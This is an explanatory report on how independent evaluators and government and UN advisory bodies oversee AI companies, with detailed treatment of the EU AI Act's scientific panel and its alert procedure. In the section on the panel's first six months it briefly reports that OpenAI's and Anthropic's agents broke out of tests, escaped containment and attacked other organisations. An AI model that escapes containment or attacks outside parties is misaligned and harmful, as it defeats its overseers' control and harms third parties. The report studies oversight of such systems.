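OpenAI and Anthropic choose the organisations that examine them. METR takes no payment for its assessments and Transluce takes none for its pilot, so neither would lose a fee by being critical. But METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and an assessor would lose much of its purpose without access to a leading company. That makes it dependent on the companies, much like an adviser who hopes to be reappointed.

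Commercial ties can be closer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate Anthropic's models, while Accenture helps other companies adopt AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That money could pay to train many competent assessors, but it also gives Accenture a large investment to protect. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

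A shared body could choose assessors or set minimum terms for them, so that no company could seek out a lenient one. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight. Its founders would be the same companies it is meant to hold to their commitments. OpenAI confirmed that it was discussing a common safety framework with the other two, but the name, the timetable and the possible leaders come from the unnamed sources.

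### Giving the findings to people with a veto

OpenAI's pilot connects inside access to formal power only through the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will send the committee its complete, unredacted findings, and can bring it disputes over access or redactions that OpenAI's managers do not resolve. Committee members will therefore have information that the company's managers did not write, and they can ask OpenAI to delay a release while it deals with what Transluce found.

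That could make Transluce's six-week assessment more influential than a longer one that ended only in a public report. Its influence depends on directors willing to read a technical document and act on it against their colleagues' wishes. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December 2026. If their findings lead the committee to delay a model, the public may never learn why, because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

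## AI advisory bodies appointed by governments and the United Nations

Transluce and METR can inspect an AI company only on terms that the company accepts. A government can demand information by law and fine a company that withholds it, so advisers who influence a government could affect every AI company at once. Since 2018, several governments and the United Nations have appointed advisers on AI. The best-documented case is a group of experts in Brussels whose voluntary guidelines became a source for the European Union's AI Act.

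### The European expert group and its red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies. Its 52 members came from companies, trade associations, universities and civil society, and a former president of Nokia chaired it. The Commission presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019.

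Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, attacked the group's ethics guidelines as soon as they were published. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he complained that industry dominated the group and that only four members were ethicists. He and a fellow member from the retailer Zalando had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the chairman first asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and industry representatives then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published text used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

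Metzinger (2019) had made the same complaint before the guidelines came out, in slides presented at the European Parliament in March, which stated that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumers' organisation, told the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term disappeared. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reported that Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, and that a section on long-term risks had also been lost. These accounts come from people who lost the argument, but they agree with each other.

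Industry defended the result as a workable compromise. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called it a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced it, and praised the plan to test it. Companies are probably more willing to try guidelines that their own representatives helped to write, and more than 350 organisations joined the trial that began that June. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, even Metzinger called the text "the best in the world on the subject", though he was not proud of it.

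### From voluntary guidelines to the AI Act

At first, the guidelines from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI seemed to have little effect on policy. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its February 2020 white paper on regulating AI. But when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from the group's guidelines. The EU adopted the Act in 2024.

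| Idea | What the expert group did with it | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight, robustness, data quality and transparency | Made them requirements in its voluntary guidelines | Makes them binding for high-risk systems |
| Stricter rules for riskier uses | Recommended this in June 2019 | Uses it as the structure of the whole law |
| Scoring of citizens | Listed it as a "critical concern", then recommended a ban on mass scoring in June 2019 | Bans harmful or unjustified social scoring |
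| Lethal autonomous weapons | Listed them as a "critical concern" | Exempts military uses |
| Systems that people cannot control | Dropped the red line, by Metzinger's account | Bans none, but makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks |
| Environmental well-being | Made it a requirement in its guidelines | Leaves it mostly to voluntary codes |

The Commission's explanation is better evidence of influence than these matches, because it names the guidelines as a source. It is still not conclusive, since a sponsor that wants a law to look well founded has a reason to cite its experts. The group probably did not cause the decision to legislate, and its influence was mostly on the content of the law. Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI in July 2019, while seeking the presidency of the Commission, and took office that December. She had little time to keep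 her promise, and the group had already given her officials a finished list of requirements.

The charge of ethics washing is partly right. The compromise let companies avoid firm prohibitions in 2019, and the EU's ban on social scoring did not apply until February 2025. But if the guidelines were meant only as a substitute for regulation, they failed, because companies now face fines for breaking rules that began as voluntary commitments.

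### Two boards that closed

The British government appointed its AI Council in 2019 as an independent committee of experts from business, universities and the public sector. The council advised on matters such as skills, data and how to get more organisations to use AI. In January 2021 it published an *AI Roadmap* with 16 recommendations, including a national AI strategy. Ministers announced in March that they would write one and published it in September. The timing suggests that the council had some influence, but Canada, France and Germany already had such strategies, so Britain would probably have written one anyway.

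The UK government closed its AI Council in 2023, when members' terms were ending. By then ministers were more worried about the dangers of the most powerful models, and they gave a new taskforce £100 million to study them. The taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute, whose staff test models themselves. The Conservatives governed throughout the council's life, though under four prime ministers. The closure looks more like a move from consulting experts to employing them than a punishment for unwelcome advice.

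The US Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board lasted about nine months. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in October 2023 to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The 22 members announced in April 2024 included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. In November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that set out what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others should do to reduce risks. Some of the companies it addressed had helped to write it.

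On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The department ended the membership of all its advisory committees the same day, so the board's closure is weak evidence of what the new administration thought of its advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act could not have prevented the closure, because it regulates how committees work but does not entitle them to continue. The department did not replace the board with a similar one that year. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about threats, which would help companies defend themselves but would not advise the government on policy.

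### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act requires the European Commission to have a scientific panel, so the Commission cannot abolish the panel without persuading the European Parliament and the member states to change the law. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works.

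The Commission still has most of the usual means of control. It chooses the panel's members for two-year terms and decides whether to renew them. It can dismiss a member only for stated causes, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality, but it can let a term expire without such a cause. It appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation. The panel needs its secretariat's consent for its rules of procedure, and the Commission's AI Office helps run the secretariat.

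Governments limited the Commission's choice of members for its scientific panel. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) describes how member states pressed for national quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert and wanted people with direct experience of testing advanced models. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 members, 49 of them from the EU, Iceland and Norway. They include several of the specialists Zenner had hoped for, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel.

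Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release those of the earlier expert group, saying they contained personal data. The rule is harder to apply when a contract is with a member's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, sits on the panel, and Apollo agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models. Such work gives him knowledge the AI Office needs, but also a reason to stay on good terms with a company the office regulates.

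#### How an alert works

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". This is a legal trigger, though a weak one, because it forces the AI Office to make a decision without determining what the decision will be:

1. Members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it should count as a model with systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
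2. They draft a reasoned alert that identifies the developer and the relevant facts. They can do this on their own initiative.
3. A majority of all members must approve it. With 60 members that means 31 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until it arrives.
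5. The AI Office then closes the alert or begins to act. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the developer. In serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for information from a company, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The regulation also does not clearly require anyone to publish alerts. A closed alert might therefore stay secret, which would make it much easier to override than a recommendation from Britain's Climate Change Committee.

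Members may also find it hard to gather evidence. A request for a company's documents needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the office agrees, only the member leading the task and the assigned contributors, normally two, may see the documents. The other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without seeing all the evidence. Members receive fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would be unpaid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

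### What the panel did in its first six months

The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent AI developers its first formal questions, which covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

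By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a special meeting of the panel for 9 October. The members discussed these incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and the possibility of AI systems improving themselves. Seven years earlier, long-term dangers of this kind had been too contentious for the expert group's guidelines.

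Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the panel advised the AI Office to question the companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. This is doubtful because the August questions had already covered all three subjects. The panel more plausibly influenced later questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, after 9 October members contributed questions about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed.

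On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Some of the wording may have come from the panel, but officials who had read about the attacks would have needed little advice to ask how many there were. The Commission also had other experts to consult. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it recognise models that might escape human oversight.

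At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what to work on, and the Commission had reported no qualified alert. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little once the AI Office was investigating them. According to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning in early December to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps before the end of the month. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

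The proceedings may depend on whether the AI Act covers models that a company is still testing. Some lawyers think it does not, but a Commission official told reporters that the Act does apply once such a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts disagree with the official, the panel may be unable to use an alert to trigger action over a dangerous model until its developer releases it.

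### The advisory forum

The AI Act also created an advisory forum for companies, researchers and civil society. It cannot send alerts. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights is one of its five permanent members, along with the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies (FRA, 2026). The Commission chose another 174 members from more than 700 applications. A forum of that size can represent many interests, but its members will have trouble agreeing on anything controversial.

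The AI Act guarantees that the EU AI Act Advisory Forum exists, but did not guarantee that it would be set up promptly. The Commission took nine months to choose the members after applications closed, and the forum first met on 19 June 2026 and again on 16 November. As a result, it missed the drafting of important guidelines in the first half of the year, including those on high-risk systems, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, published by ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that promotes civil society's part in the forum.

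### The United Nations

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a 39-member High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed an international scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, a fund for poorer countries and several other institutions. Three days later governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. They did not agree to create the fund and asked only for options for voluntary financing.

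Such a short interval is not evidence of extraordinary influence, because diplomats had been negotiating the compact for months and the advisory body had published an interim report in December 2023, so each could draw on the other's work. Canada and France had also proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The advisory body probably helped governments settle on a particular design. Governments accepted the panel but postponed the fund, which suggests that they preferred the cheaper proposals.

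The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and appointed 40 experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first dialogue met in Geneva. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It warned that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology. Maria Ressa, a journalist and one of the panel's two chairs, explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that members included only findings with broad scientific support. This makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it may also make the panel slow to report new dangers.

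The UN scientific panel on AI can describe policies but has no mandate to prescribe them, and governments do not have to respond to it. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) doubts that the panel's work can be purely scientific, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves political choices. He also argues that spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, as the panel recommends, would make them more dependent on the few companies whose power concerns the panel.

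No government is known to have changed a law or a plan because of the preliminary report. Six months is too short to expect that, and the first full report is due in 2027. Any influence will probably be slow and hard to trace, like what Weiss called enlightenment. As the UN panel's other chair, Bengio could warn the world that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI. He also belongs to the EU's panel, where he and 30 colleagues could make a regulator decide within weeks whether to act on a particular model.

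### Law, triggers and changes of government

| Body | Legal basis | What must follow its advice | What happened by late 2026 | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Commission decision | Nothing | Finished its work in 2020 | Moderate, on the content of the AI Act |
| UK AI Council | Ministerial decision | Nothing | Closed in 2023 | Weak |
| US safety and security board | Presidential order | Nothing | Closed in January 2025 | Weak, for one voluntary framework |
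| EU scientific panel | AI Act | A decision by the AI Office on each alert | Active, with no alert reported | Weak, on the wording of questions |
| EU advisory forum | AI Act | Nothing | Active, after two meetings | None yet |
| UN advisory body | Secretary-general's decision | Nothing | Finished its work in 2024 | Weak to moderate, on the design of the panel and dialogue |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Governments discuss its report | Active, with a preliminary report | None yet |

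Whether a board has a legal basis best explains whether its sponsor can close it suddenly. Ministers and presidents closed the British and American boards without asking a legislature, but the European Commission cannot close its scientific panel that way. However, the panel is only six months old and has not yet had a hostile sponsor. A sponsor can also keep a board that the law requires but replace its members, as Kennedy did with the US vaccine advisers.

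A board's survival is a poor guide to its influence. The expert group had no statute or legal trigger and no longer exists, yet it has the strongest claim to have changed a law. Its finished work became useful when a new leader wanted legislation. In Washington, a new leader ended a board within hours. The effect of a change of government therefore depended on what the incoming leader wanted. The British council closed without a change of governing party.

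Only the EU's scientific panel has a legal trigger, and its members have apparently not used it. If they send an alert and the Commission acts on it, that one case won't show whether the Commission acted because of the trigger, the members' expertise or its own existing plans. An alert about a danger that officials had missed or wanted to ignore would be much better evidence. So would a case in which the AI Office closed a reasoned alert and later had to defend that decision in public.
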